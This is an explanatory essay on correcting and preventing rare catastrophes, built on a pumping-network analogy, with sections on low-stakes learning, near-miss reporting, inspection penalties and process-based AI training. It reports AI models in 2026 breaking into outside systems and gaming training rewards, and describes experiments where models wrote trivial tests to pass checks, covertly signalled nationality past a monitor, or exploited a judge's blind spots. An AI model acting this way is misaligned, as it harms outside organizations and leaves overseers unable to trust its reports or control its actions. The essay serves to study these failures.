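An AI tool used in 2025 to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, shows what can happen when a reviewer looks only for visible benefits. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The test was whether a contract directly supported patient care.

The tool was a language model following written instructions, and nobody had trained it on what happened after earlier cancellations, so this case cannot show that AI systems learn to cut protection. A human reviewer given the same instructions might have flagged many of the same contracts. A flag was only a recommendation, so the figure of 2,000 does not measure how much the department lost.

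Suppose the owner of the pumping network asked whether each contract directly moves water. The pumps would pass every day. The standby generators would fail on every day without a blackout, and a contract to test the generators would fail even during one. The owner would be sorting contracts by how close they are to the visible result, without considering what would happen if they ended. Some supporting services are wasteful, but the owner couldn't use this test to distinguish them from the ones that prevent a disaster.

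Anyone who plans to use such a tool can first test it on pairs of invented contracts. The contracts in each pair have the same cost and the same distance from the patient, but one guards against a rare failure and the other does very little. If the tool flags both equally often, it is not accounting for that difference. The tester can then change the instructions so that the tool assesses what would happen if each contract lapsed, how likely that is and how much harm it would do, and run the same pairs again.

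## Judge whether correction can come in time

Continual correction handles most failures in a pumping network well, and Christiano has worked out in some detail when it is enough. His argument is the strongest case for continual correction, and it also helps identify the failures that correction can't handle.

### The low-stakes argument

Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little, so people need to care only about a system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may behave badly for a while, but those decisions do little harm, and the system adapts as its owner keeps training it on new results. The designer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every awkward situation and can concentrate on giving the system a good objective.

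The formal version concerns *regret*, the total value lost compared with a system that had pursued the owner's aims from the start. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has trained on a decision's results, and *T* the total number of decisions. The aim is to keep regret to the order of

ρ*k*√*T*

"Of the order" means that the true figure may differ by a constant factor. Because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, a hundred times as many decisions bring only ten times as much regret, and the regret per decision shrinks towards zero. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training by small steps, if the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped). Neural networks don't have convex loss functions, so Christiano gives reasons to expect a similar result for them but doesn't prove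 it.

Suppose the system decides every day whether to clear weeds from around a pump, the wrong choice costs $1,000, and retraining takes 30 days. In a century the system makes 36,500 decisions, and the bound is $1,000 × 30 × 191, or about $5.7 million. Making the wrong choice every day would cost $36.5 million. Correction therefore saves the owner most of the possible loss, and the share saved grows the longer the system runs.

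The system decides once a year whether to keep the generators. Keeping them is worth $4 million a year after their cost, or $400 million over a century, and one wrong decision can cost $1 billion. With a delay of one year, the bound is $1 billion × 1 × 10, or $10 billion. This is 25 times the amount at stake, so a system that never kept the generators would satisfy it. The bound falls below the amount at stake only after 62,500 years.

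Christiano could reasonably object to that figure for ρ, because he defines ρ by expected value. A year without generators costs only $4 million in expectation, which lowers the bound to $40 million. But to train the system on expected value, the owner would have to charge it $5 million for every year without generators, whether or not a flood occurred. An owner who could set that charge would already have estimated the counterfactual benefit. Yearly surplus also averages out to the right figure, but single years can differ by $1 billion, so a bound for a system trained on surplus has to allow for that difference. Christiano acknowledges this limit. He proposed the low-stakes case to isolate the problem of finding a good objective, which the owner still has to solve.

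His *k* also covers only the time needed to train on results already observed. The full correction delay includes the wait for a result that exposes the mistake, which averages 200 years for the generators.

Keeping the stakes of every decision low doesn't guarantee safety either. Christiano imagines a world where any big change must happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and points out that things could still go badly wrong if nobody understood the pieces. The pumping network could lose its generators this way. If each skipped weekly test makes them 0.4 percentage points less likely to start, one skipped test adds only $20,000 to the expected yearly loss. After 250 skipped tests, a little under five years' worth, the generators won't start at all.

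### When one mistake is too many

Christiano treats disasters as a separate problem, which he calls learning with catastrophes. He uses "catastrophe" to mean an event so bad that people aren't willing to let it happen even once.

The system works through a series of episodes, such as years of running the pumps. A judge can read the transcript of any episode, real or invented, and decide whether the system made a catastrophically bad decision. During a real episode there is no time to ask the judge, and a single real catastrophe counts as failure. A training method is better if it has a lower chance of ever producing a catastrophe and earns more reward if it doesn't produce one. The system has to perform as well as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

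With unlimited computing power, the designer could solve this problem by searching every possible situation before each real episode. Whenever the search found one in which the system would fail, the designer would add it to the training data with a penalty and search again, until no failures remained. The system would then learn from disasters that never happened. This search is difficult because even a power grid with 30 components, each working or broken, can be in more than a billion states. Christiano suggests replacing the full search with an opponent trained to find failures. The real episode begins once the opponent has found no failure in a set number of consecutive attempts. The system's safety then depends on how thoroughly the opponent searches.

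Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, tried a version of this in 2022. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler describes trying to stop a language model from ever introducing a new injury when it continued a fan fiction story. The researchers trained a second model to reject sentences that described injuries, paid people to write examples that would fool it, and trained it on the successful ones. It became harder to fool with the kinds of attack it had trained on. But its reliability on ordinary text, where they had hoped for several extra nines, did not measurably improve, and Ziegler thought other attacks would probably still work. He called the results "a little bit disappointing". Models have improved enormously since then, so this is mainly evidence of how hard the problem looked in 2022.

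The framework also assumes that some policy is safe whatever happens. No policy could meet this condition if the judge looked only at outcomes, since a storm might break the flood wall and flood the district however many generators it had. The judge must therefore ask whether the decision was bad given what the system could observe. This may be beyond any human judge when the system is very capable, because a catastrophic action might look harmless. Christiano would give the job to people working with other AI systems.

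Another approach lets the learner ask for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that most learning methods with formal guarantees assume every mistake is recoverable. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 wrong. Its error rate is 1% and falling, which is good by the usual standard. But if each mistake has a one in ten chance of causing irreparable harm, the system's chance of avoiding such harm in all 100 is about 1 in 38,000.

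Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, instead of adding up rewards, and want the total extra risk to approach zero. The learner never observes these chances, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe happened, but it can ask a mentor what the mentor would do. Plaut and colleagues first show that, in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid catastrophe every time.

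The second result is more hopeful, but needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when nothing is at risk. The other is that advice carries over between similar situations. If μ(*x*, *a*) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action *a* in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) is what the mentor would do there, they require

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (distance between *x* and *x*′)

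for some constant *L*. The learner can then ask less and less often, while its total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that this total shrinks as the planned run gets longer, and not as time passes within a run. A learner with a longer run ahead can ask more questions in total and still ask less often.

The guarantee is weak where a small difference in the situation, such as one closed reserve power station, greatly changes the danger. It also ensures only that the system is nearly as safe as its mentor, so a system that learned from a manager who ignored blackouts would end up cutting the generators too.

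### Do small failures come first?

Optimists can reply that large disasters seldom come without warning. A grid that has a long blackout once in 200 years probably has short ones much more often. If it has four short blackouts in a typical decade, its owner has a 95% chance of seeing one within seven and a half years. The owner would have to wait 598 years for the same chance of seeing a flood.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, gave this idea its best-known form in 1931. He estimated from insurance and company files that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 similar accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing minor accidents would reduce major ones in proportion.

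Other researchers dispute this. Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, argued in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can now check the original files, and that serious injuries had declined more slowly than minor ones. Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that in Finnish construction, more fatal accidents tended to go with fewer reported non-fatal ones. Under-reporting may explain some of that, but if so, a low count of minor accidents is even less reassuring. At Texas City, too, the injury rate improved while leaks became more frequent.

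The two sides can both be right, because Heinrich's ratio was about accidents of the same kind. Small failures warn of a large one only if they are early stages of the same process. Suppose the pumping network records 300 slips and falls and 30 power interruptions in a decade. A campaign that halves the slips and falls reduces the total by 45% but leaves the risk of a flood unchanged.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has looked for such steps since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Nuclear plants must report equipment failures and other unplanned events. Analysts use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that an event would have led to reactor core damage, given what went wrong. They call the event a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand.

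The owner of the pumps could do the same with the grid operator's log. Suppose it lists four short blackouts in ten years, and engineers estimate that three of them had a 1% chance of becoming a long one and the fourth had a 2% chance. These chances add up to 5% in ten years, or 1 in 200 a year, which is the true risk. A count of floods over the same decade would have put the risk at zero. The estimate depends on the engineers' percentages, and it leaves out any blackout that could come about in a way they hadn't thought of.

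Recording a precursor helps only if someone acts on it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments shut off the emergency cooling water. The plant was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that had designed the reactor warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could leave the core uncovered, but the company had not sent its customers new instructions by March 1979, when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake, and part of the core melted.

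### Near misses

Aviation has gone furthest in collecting reports of near misses. It did so after a TWA airliner approaching Washington in December 1974 hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a controller's clearance and descended too early. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake about six weeks before and narrowly missed the ridge, but United had warned only its own pilots.

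The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to spread such warnings. NASA runs the system because it has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names from the reports. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can normally escape a fine or suspension. Pilots therefore have a personal reason to report near misses, unlike managers judged on yearly surplus.

Nobody gets a similar reward for acting on the reports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed earlier flight records and found more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 on which a helicopter and an airliner had come within a nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, the aircraft were much closer. The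 data would have supported moving the helicopter route years earlier.

People may also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) found that participants rated the manager of a space mission that had escaped failure by luck almost as highly as one whose mission had gone smoothly. In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through a storm. Those who knew that earlier rovers had come through storms unharmed were more willing to take the risk, even though everyone received the same odds of damage. They seem to have taken the near misses as proof that driving through a storm was safe.

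A lucky escape is good news, but it should count for very little. Suppose the owner thinks it equally likely that a short blackout has a 1 in 10 or a 1 in 100 chance of turning into a long one. After one short blackout that ends harmlessly, the probability that the 1 in 10 figure is right falls from 50% to 48%. The owner has also learned that the grid can fail, which is usually more important.

The description of a near miss affects how people respond. In later experiments, published in 2012, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin found that people became more careful when a near miss looked like a disaster that almost happened, and less careful when it looked like a disaster the system had withstood. The owner's log should therefore record how close the event came to disaster. "The pumps stopped for 40 minutes, and the district floods after 60" is more useful to the next manager than "short blackout,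 no damage".

### Other people's disasters

An owner can also learn from someone else's flood. Fifty unprotected networks on separate grids have a 22% chance each year of at least one flood, so the first comes after about four and a half years on average. The other 49 owners can then buy generators. If this takes them two years, a second network has a 39% chance of flooding in the meantime, so the delay matters even when every owner draws the right conclusion immediately.

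*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes an AI training method whose stated aim is to never repeat the same mistake. Agents keep a shared table of actions that have led to catastrophe and the situations in which they took them. Once an action is in the table, no agent can choose it again in that situation. In a small grid world with patches of lava, agents with the table made fewer catastrophic mistakes and earned more reward than agents trained by the ordinary method or by several others designed for safety. The advantage was larger when several agents shared what they had learned.

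Unlike Meyer's householders, these agents never forget. But each catastrophic action has to happen once before the table can block it, and the table helps only if exactly the same situation recurs, which is rare outside a toy world. The method also assumes that the agents can tell which action was to blame. This is often the hardest part of an accident investigation, because the decision that made the damage unavoidable may have come several steps earlier.

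Even if the networks share everything they learn from a disaster, the first victim still pays $1 billion. Sharing helps none of them if all fifty depend on one grid or if the first disaster is global.

### How long correction took in 2026

The correction delay can be measured from dated records of several incidents at AI companies in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the following day it had found that its models had breached three outside organizations, the first in April.

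OpenAI's agents had also gained access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs those dates from emails and messages released to the Australian parliament.

| | Anthropic's test breaches | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First event | April | June 19 |
| Company found it | July 24 | By August 12 |
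| Company told those affected | July 27 | September 10 |
| First protective step | July 23, when Anthropic stopped its cyber tests | September 15, when the agency took the portal offline |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the incident and at least 29 more to email the agency, which acted five days later. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days to the email because it was still June 18 in the United States. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited to establish more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he now thinks it better to warn people with partial information.

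OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and kept many other workloads stopped until they met stricter security rules. Anthropic paused its riskier training on unreleased models for several weeks and, according to Nolan (2026), was the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. In September another OpenAI model gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models again. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to October 1.

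An optimist can find much support in these incidents. None was a catastrophe, yet two fiercely competing companies gave up training time because of them. One company's disclosure led its rival to find similar breaches within three days. Some corrections came before any known harm to outsiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training in February after a model began to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them as faulty. During limited, monitored use of a model inside the company, OpenAI also found unwanted behaviour that its evaluations had missed, according to a statement quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi. Trying a system on a small scale first is a direct way to reduce ρ. These measures are close to the policy in OpenAI's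 *How we think about safety and alignment*, which holds that the best time to act is before risks fully materialize.

One reason for pessimism is that the companies found both sets of breaches long after they happened. The evidence of Anthropic's breaches was in its own transcripts for about three months, and finding it took a day once somebody looked. Until then, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests. O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the organizations hadn't noticed either, and Kwon accepted that the Australian breach might have stayed undiscovered without OpenAI's email. Earlier checks at Anthropic also missed problems. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false alarms, and Anthropic later wrote that its audits before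 release "did not warn us" that the models had problems this serious.

The order of events also supports the pessimist. The Medicare access came weeks before OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first breach came earlier still. Either could have served as a precursor, but nobody knew about them in time. OpenAI's August pause did not prevent the September incident, although the company seems to have responded to it in days instead of months. In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not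 verified this.

The usual delay is probably longer than these, because the incidents that take longest to find are not yet on the list. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. In October it was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

On these dates, a company could have corrected a harm that took a year to build up, but not one that ran its course in a few weeks, unless somebody had been watching as it happened. The optimist is right that warnings changed how the companies behaved, but the changes would have come too late for a fast disaster. We can't tell from these incidents how fast the first real disaster would be.

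### Four conditions for timely correction

An owner who wants to rely on correction instead of paying for protection in advance should check that four conditions all hold.

1. *A precursor exists.* Some smaller, more frequent event has to lie on the same path as the disaster. Short blackouts qualify for the pumping network. A drop in staff injuries doesn't.
2. *Somebody records it.* For the pumps this means the grid operator's log, and a log that nobody reads is no better than a missing one.
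3. *Somebody gains by acting on it.* If the manager's bonus depends on surplus, a report of three short blackouts is a reason to spend $1 million and lose part of the bonus. The owner could give the decision to an engineer on a fixed salary, or make the purchase automatic after a set number of blackouts.
4. *The delay is shorter than the path to disaster.* The owner should add up the time it takes to notice the precursor, decide, and install the protection, and compare the total with the time left.

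The last condition is the easiest to get wrong, because the path can become shorter without anyone noticing. Suppose the owner reviews the log every five years and needs two more years to install generators, so correction can take up to seven years. At a yearly risk of 1 in 200, the chance of a flood in that time is 3%. If the grid operator closes its reserve power stations and the risk rises to 1 in 20, the chance is 30%. Reviewing the log every year would cut the maximum delay to three years and the chance to 14%. To lower it much further, the owner would have to arrange for generators to arrive within weeks, or keep the ones already there.

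## Score the procedure

A correction that depends on warnings may come too late, but an owner can check today whether the generators are there and whether they start. *Process-based evaluation* means scoring how somebody made a decision, or what precautions they took, regardless of the result. The owner chooses the precautions, has them inspected and charges the manager for any that are missing. The owner therefore charges a manager who has cut the generators even in a year without a blackout, but not one who kept them in working order, even if a storm breaks the flood wall.

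### The arithmetic of inspection

Suppose that each year there is a 25% chance of an unannounced inspection. Cutting the generators saves $1 million a year, so a penalty of *F* outweighs the saving if

0.25 × *F* > $1 million

Any penalty above $4 million is therefore enough. More generally, let *c* be the yearly cost of a precaution, *q* the yearly chance of an inspection and *s* the chance that the inspector notices a missing precaution. The penalty must exceed *c*/(*qs*). If inspectors overlook half of the missing generators, the threshold doubles to $8 million.

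The inspection penalty works even if no flood occurs. A company worth $50 million has little reason to fear a billion-dollar loss it could never pay, but it can pay a $4 million penalty. The penalty is also below the $10 million cap that kept an AI system in training from registering the full loss from a flood. The chance of at least one inspection in a decade is 94%, compared with 5% for a long blackout, so even someone who learns only from experience will probably encounter the penalty.

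The inspections have to be unpredictable. If the inspector came every fourth year, the company could pay for generators in that year only. When an AI system sets the budget, the owner can check the generator line in the budget every year, and a penalty of just over $1 million is enough to keep the money there. Somebody still has to visit the site to check whether the generators start.

The $4 million threshold also assumes an optimizer that cares about its average score. It is too low if the owner promotes whichever manager has the higher surplus. With a penalty of $4.1 million, a manager who cut the generators would still be ahead after ten years 53% of the time, because even two penalties would cost less than the $10 million saved. Inspecting more often helps here, even if the average charge stays the same. Each row of this table charges a manager without generators an average of $1.5 million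 a year:

| Yearly chance of inspection | Penalty | Chance that the manager who cut is ahead after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.5 million | 0% |
| 50% | $3 million | 17% |
| 25% | $6 million | 24% |
| 3% | $50 million | 74% |

Frequency matters even more for the forgetful householder in Meyer's storm shutter game. If inspections came in about one year in four, someone who reacts to them as that householder reacts to storms, and ignores the penalties they avoided, would pay for generators in about one year in four. Raising the penalty would not change this, because the learning rule has no term for the penalty's size.

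### Regulation or liability

Instead of inspecting precautions, a government can make whoever causes a disaster pay for the harm. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that determine which works better. The pumping network gives a mixed answer:

| Question | Liability does better if | Regulation does better if | The pumping network |
|---|---|---|---|
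| Who knows more about the risk? | The company does | The authority does | The company knows its pumps, but a regulator may know more about the grid |
| Could the company pay for the harm? | Yes | No | It could pay $50 million of $1 billion |
| Would the victims sue? | Yes | Perhaps not | Probably, since everyone would know whose pumps stopped |
| What does it cost to run? | Court cases are rare | Inspections are cheap | One court case in 200 years, against a visit every four |

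The company's inability to pay outweighs the rest, because it leaves the generators worth only $250,000 a year to the company. Shavell argues that societies already broadly follow this reasoning. They leave the typical case of one person injuring another mainly to the courts and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment.

Regulation has a weakness too, because the regulator doesn't know everything about each company. Suppose a regulator oversees ten networks, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a long blackout every year. Two protect towns, where a flood would cost $1 billion, and eight protect farmland, where it would cost $100 million. Generators cost $1 million a year per network and save an expected $5 million a year in a town but only $500,000 on farmland. If only the towns have generators, the net gain is $8 million a year. If the regulator can't tell the networks apart and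 requires generators everywhere, the net gain falls to $4 million.

Liability would lead to the best arrangement if every company knew its own risk and could pay in full, and if victims sued at least one time in five. If each company were worth only $50 million, none would install a generator under liability alone. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell concludes that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that using both is generally best. The regulator could require generators where it knows a flood would be very costly, and leave the courts to deal with smaller dangers that only the company can see, such as a cracked pump casing that might do $2 million of damage. A rule can also protect residents when a company underestimates the risk of a flood and so has little fear of a lawsuit.

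### Small fines, often

In four behavioural studies, 816 students and online participants repeatedly faced a temptation to break a rule. Frequent inspections with low fines prevented more violations than rare inspections with high fines, even though the expected cost of a violation was the same. The difference was greatest among people who had broken the rule most often when nobody was enforcing it.

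The advantage persisted when the researchers announced the size of the fine in advance, so the participants weren't simply unaware of it. They seem to have given too little weight to an event they rarely experienced, as people did in Horowitz and Plonsky's gamble. The advantage was larger when inspections were rarer and disappeared when they were moderately common. On this account, an owner who already inspects fairly often would gain little from inspecting more often.

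Speed cameras give similar evidence from real life. *Learning from Law Enforcement* (Dušek and Traxler, 2020) followed more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and their rate of reoffending by 70%. A higher fine had little further effect.

Studies of workplace safety give less support to small fines. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* cites several studies in which high penalties made enforcement work better and low ones did not, although one American study linked fewer deaths to inspections and consultations, not to higher average penalties. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* reports larger effects from inspections that led to penalties than from those that didn't. The only randomized trial of enforcement in that review found no effect.

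These findings are compatible if the frequency of a fine helps only when the fine is large enough to matter. Many real penalties are too small. Stansbury (2024), in *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK*, found that employers caught underpaying their staff often lose little more than they had saved. A typical American firm would have to expect a 47% to 83% chance of detection before it had a financial reason to obey the law. For generators that cost $1 million a year, the equivalent penalty would be only $1.2 million to $2.1 million. At a 25% chance of inspection, the company would expect to pay at most about $530,000 a year in penalties, so it would cut the generators.

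A regulator with a small staff may still be able to make penalties likely. Kleiman and Kilmer (2009) show in *The dynamics of deterrence* that a higher chance of punishment can reduce the total amount of punishment by tipping a group from widespread violation to widespread compliance. Suppose a regulator can impose only ten penalties a year, of $6 million each, on 100 networks. If all 100 have cut their generators, each expects to pay $600,000 a year, which is less than generators cost. If fewer than 60 have cut them, each of those expects to pay more than $1 million. The regulator could announce that it will penalize violators in a named group of 50 first. Each network in that group would then expect to pay $1.2 million if they all went without generators, so buying them would be the better choice. Once they complied, the other 50 would face the same odds, and if they complied too, the regulator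 would impose no penalties.

### Reward the step

Engineers who train AI systems can similarly reward a model for its final answer (outcome supervision) or for the individual steps it takes (process supervision). Uesato and colleagues proposed step-by-step feedback in 2022 to encourage good reasoning, and Lightman and colleagues studied it further in 2023. But ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards from all the steps, so a model can still learn to take an early step that makes a later one easier to cheat on.

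Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove this incentive. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action with the highest expected value of

*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where *r*₁ is the reward for the current step, the other terms are rewards for later steps, and γ sets how much the later ones count. MONA trains it to maximize

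*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves what comes later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

If each step is one year of running the pumps, keeping the generators costs $1 million now, and an informed overseer would credit the system with $5 million for keeping them. The system therefore keeps them even if it never sees a flood. It also gains nothing from a scheme that takes two years to work, such as altering the meters this year so that generator tests skipped next year look complete.

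Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA with a language model that wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Its rewards depended on whether the test cases were correct and on how many of them the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial test cases. Its programs passed these but did badly on a separate set of thorough tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the model received less reward but wrote better programs.

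In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality and then decided each case from the rewritten text. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's with suspicion. With MONA, changing the nationality did not affect the decisions.

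The cheating came back when Farquhar and colleagues based the overseer's approval on results. A frozen model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and the rewriting was approved if the decision was correct. The model in training learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model without the monitor detecting it. Approval therefore has to depend on whether a plan looks good in advance. An owner would want the same kind of approval for generators that may stand idle for 200 years.

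MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. It may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. An overseer who thought the generators were worth less than $1 million a year would train the system to cut them. Farquhar and colleagues thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025. Their language-model tests had only two steps.

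Even a crude signal about steps can help. Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, had language models solve small grid puzzles and write rules for themselves after every few attempts. In one puzzle, the shortest route involved pushing a box into a corner it couldn't be moved out of, which carried a hidden penalty. Models that saw only their reward took this route and typically scored 45, but their true score, which included the penalty, was 35. When they also got an unexplained warning at each dangerous step, they usually took a detour that scored 43 on both measures. False warnings on half of the safe steps lowered one model's true scores by 15% on average, but by 59% in the worst puzzle. Gallego derived the warnings from the true score, which the owner of the pumps doesn't have.

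### Score a checklist

An overseer's approval can also take the form of a checklist. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained AI agents that use software tools by scoring each run on four things: which tools the agent used, what it entered into them, whether its reply was safe and whether it was helpful. Each part is a set of yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent called a required tool. Simple programs check every item except whether the agent refused a request, which another model judges. The final score is a weighted average.

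Averaging can hide a missing precaution. If a checklist for the pumping network had ten equal items, a manager who never tested the generators could still score 90%. Loye and colleagues address this by making some items non-negotiable, so that failing one is penalized across that whole part of the score.

They trained three models on 2,353 invented tasks and tested them on four safety benchmarks. The average risk score of the smallest, Qwen3-8B, fell from 52.7% to 15.9%. Training it with a simpler set of rules lowered the score to 24.2%, and using a safety classifier as the judge lowered it to 26.0%. The model's accuracy in calling software functions fell slightly, from 83.7% to 79.5%. On the larger Qwen3-14B, the checklist did only a little better than the simpler rules, with 24.8% against 26.4%.

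The agents could satisfy safety constraints by leaving out their reasoning, so Loye and colleagues deducted 0.6 points when the final response contained none. Another language model, GPT-5.1, wrote both the tasks and the checklists. This is inexpensive, but the agents learned only the precautions that GPT-5.1 included.

### Harmless or helpless?

A score for safe behaviour should not reward a system just because nothing bad happened. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, make this point about AI agents that operate phones. If a user asks an agent to download a song and the download requires payment, a safe agent asks the user before paying. An agent that taps the wrong part of the screen doesn't pay either, but only because it can't use the page.

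The PhoneSafety benchmark takes 700 such moments from real use of more than 130 apps and asks each agent for its next action, which is counted as safe, unsafe or neither. In the main analysis of 684 moments, AutoGLM 9B avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, but it chose the safe action only 19.0% of the time and did nothing relevant in the remaining 71.5% of moments. Claude Opus 4.6 avoided the unsafe action about as often, 92.1% of the time, but chose the safe one 57.9% of the time.

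Tang and colleagues also took the screenshots away from several agents on 200 of the moments. Unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because agents that couldn't see the screen mostly did nothing relevant. These agents would have scored as safer on a measure based on harm. In *RUBAS*, one of the comparison methods gave GLM-4.7-Flash an average risk of 6.9%, the lowest in the study, but the model had broken down and scored zero on function calling.

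The benchmark covers single decisions in Chinese apps and doesn't follow an agent through a whole task, but its method is easy to apply to the pumps. The owner can give the system a simulated budget in which the generator contract is about to lapse and see whether the system renews it. A system that takes no action should fail this test, even though the simulated year ends without a flood.

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) also stops an agent's task at the dangerous moment, then changes one feature of the situation. When the change meant that nobody could review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of the responses that had been safe became unsafe. The same action is more dangerous without a final check, and the models often failed to become more careful, though this doesn't show that they misbehaved because nobody was watching. An owner should therefore repeat the contract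 test with no human approval at the end.

### When the judge can't see the problem

An optimizer scored on procedure will try to satisfy the judge, and the judge makes mistakes. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, studied this with Jev, a commercial model that estimates the probability that a response is harmful. A common way to save money is to accept such a judge's confident answers and send only uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Nobody then checks the first judge's blind spot, the harmful responses that it confidently passes as safe.

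Lee and colleagues trained language models with Jev's probability as the reward and used a separate judge to measure the remaining harm. Harm in the blind spot fell in all 11 runs, but the drop was statistically significant in only seven. In the main run, it fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. The harm that Jev could detect mostly fell faster, so the blind spot's share of the remaining harm usually grew.

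The form of the reward also mattered. When Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probabilities to "safe" or "unsafe", the harm in the blind spot grew by 1.5 percentage points in one run and 1.7 in the other. But the success rate of attacks on a standard benchmark fell from 28.7% to between 16% and 17%, so anyone who looked only at the benchmark would have approved the training.

Two people then labelled 200 responses from two of the runs that used probabilities. They judged far fewer of the confident passes harmful than the measuring judge had, which suggests that that judge overstated the blind spot by a factor of seven to nine. They also often disagreed with each other. But even the strongest AI judges caught only one of the ten confident passes that the two people finally labelled harmful, so a second AI judge may share the first one's blind spot.

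An independent count of violations reveals this failure. Suppose 100 networks lack working generators, and the inspectors' method can detect 80 of them. After a year of penalties, 8 of the detectable cases and 10 of the hidden ones remain. The hidden share has risen from 20% to 56%, but the number of hidden cases has halved, so the penalties are doing good. If an independent count found 30 hidden cases instead, companies would be learning to fool the inspectors, even though the inspectors' own figures would look just as good.

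### When the checklist becomes paperwork

People can also create a record of a precaution without taking it. *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars* describes how owners could phone the city's call centre to report customers for smoking. If an inspector came, the call helped the owner avoid a fine, whether or not anyone had stopped smoking. A signed log of generator tests could likewise help staff avoid a penalty, whether or not they had run the tests.

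This failure shows up as complete records for equipment that doesn't work. Finding it takes few tests, because dead generators are much more common than floods. If one generator in ten won't start, 29 surprise tests at randomly chosen networks have a 95% chance of finding at least one dead generator.

### When inspectors are judged by results

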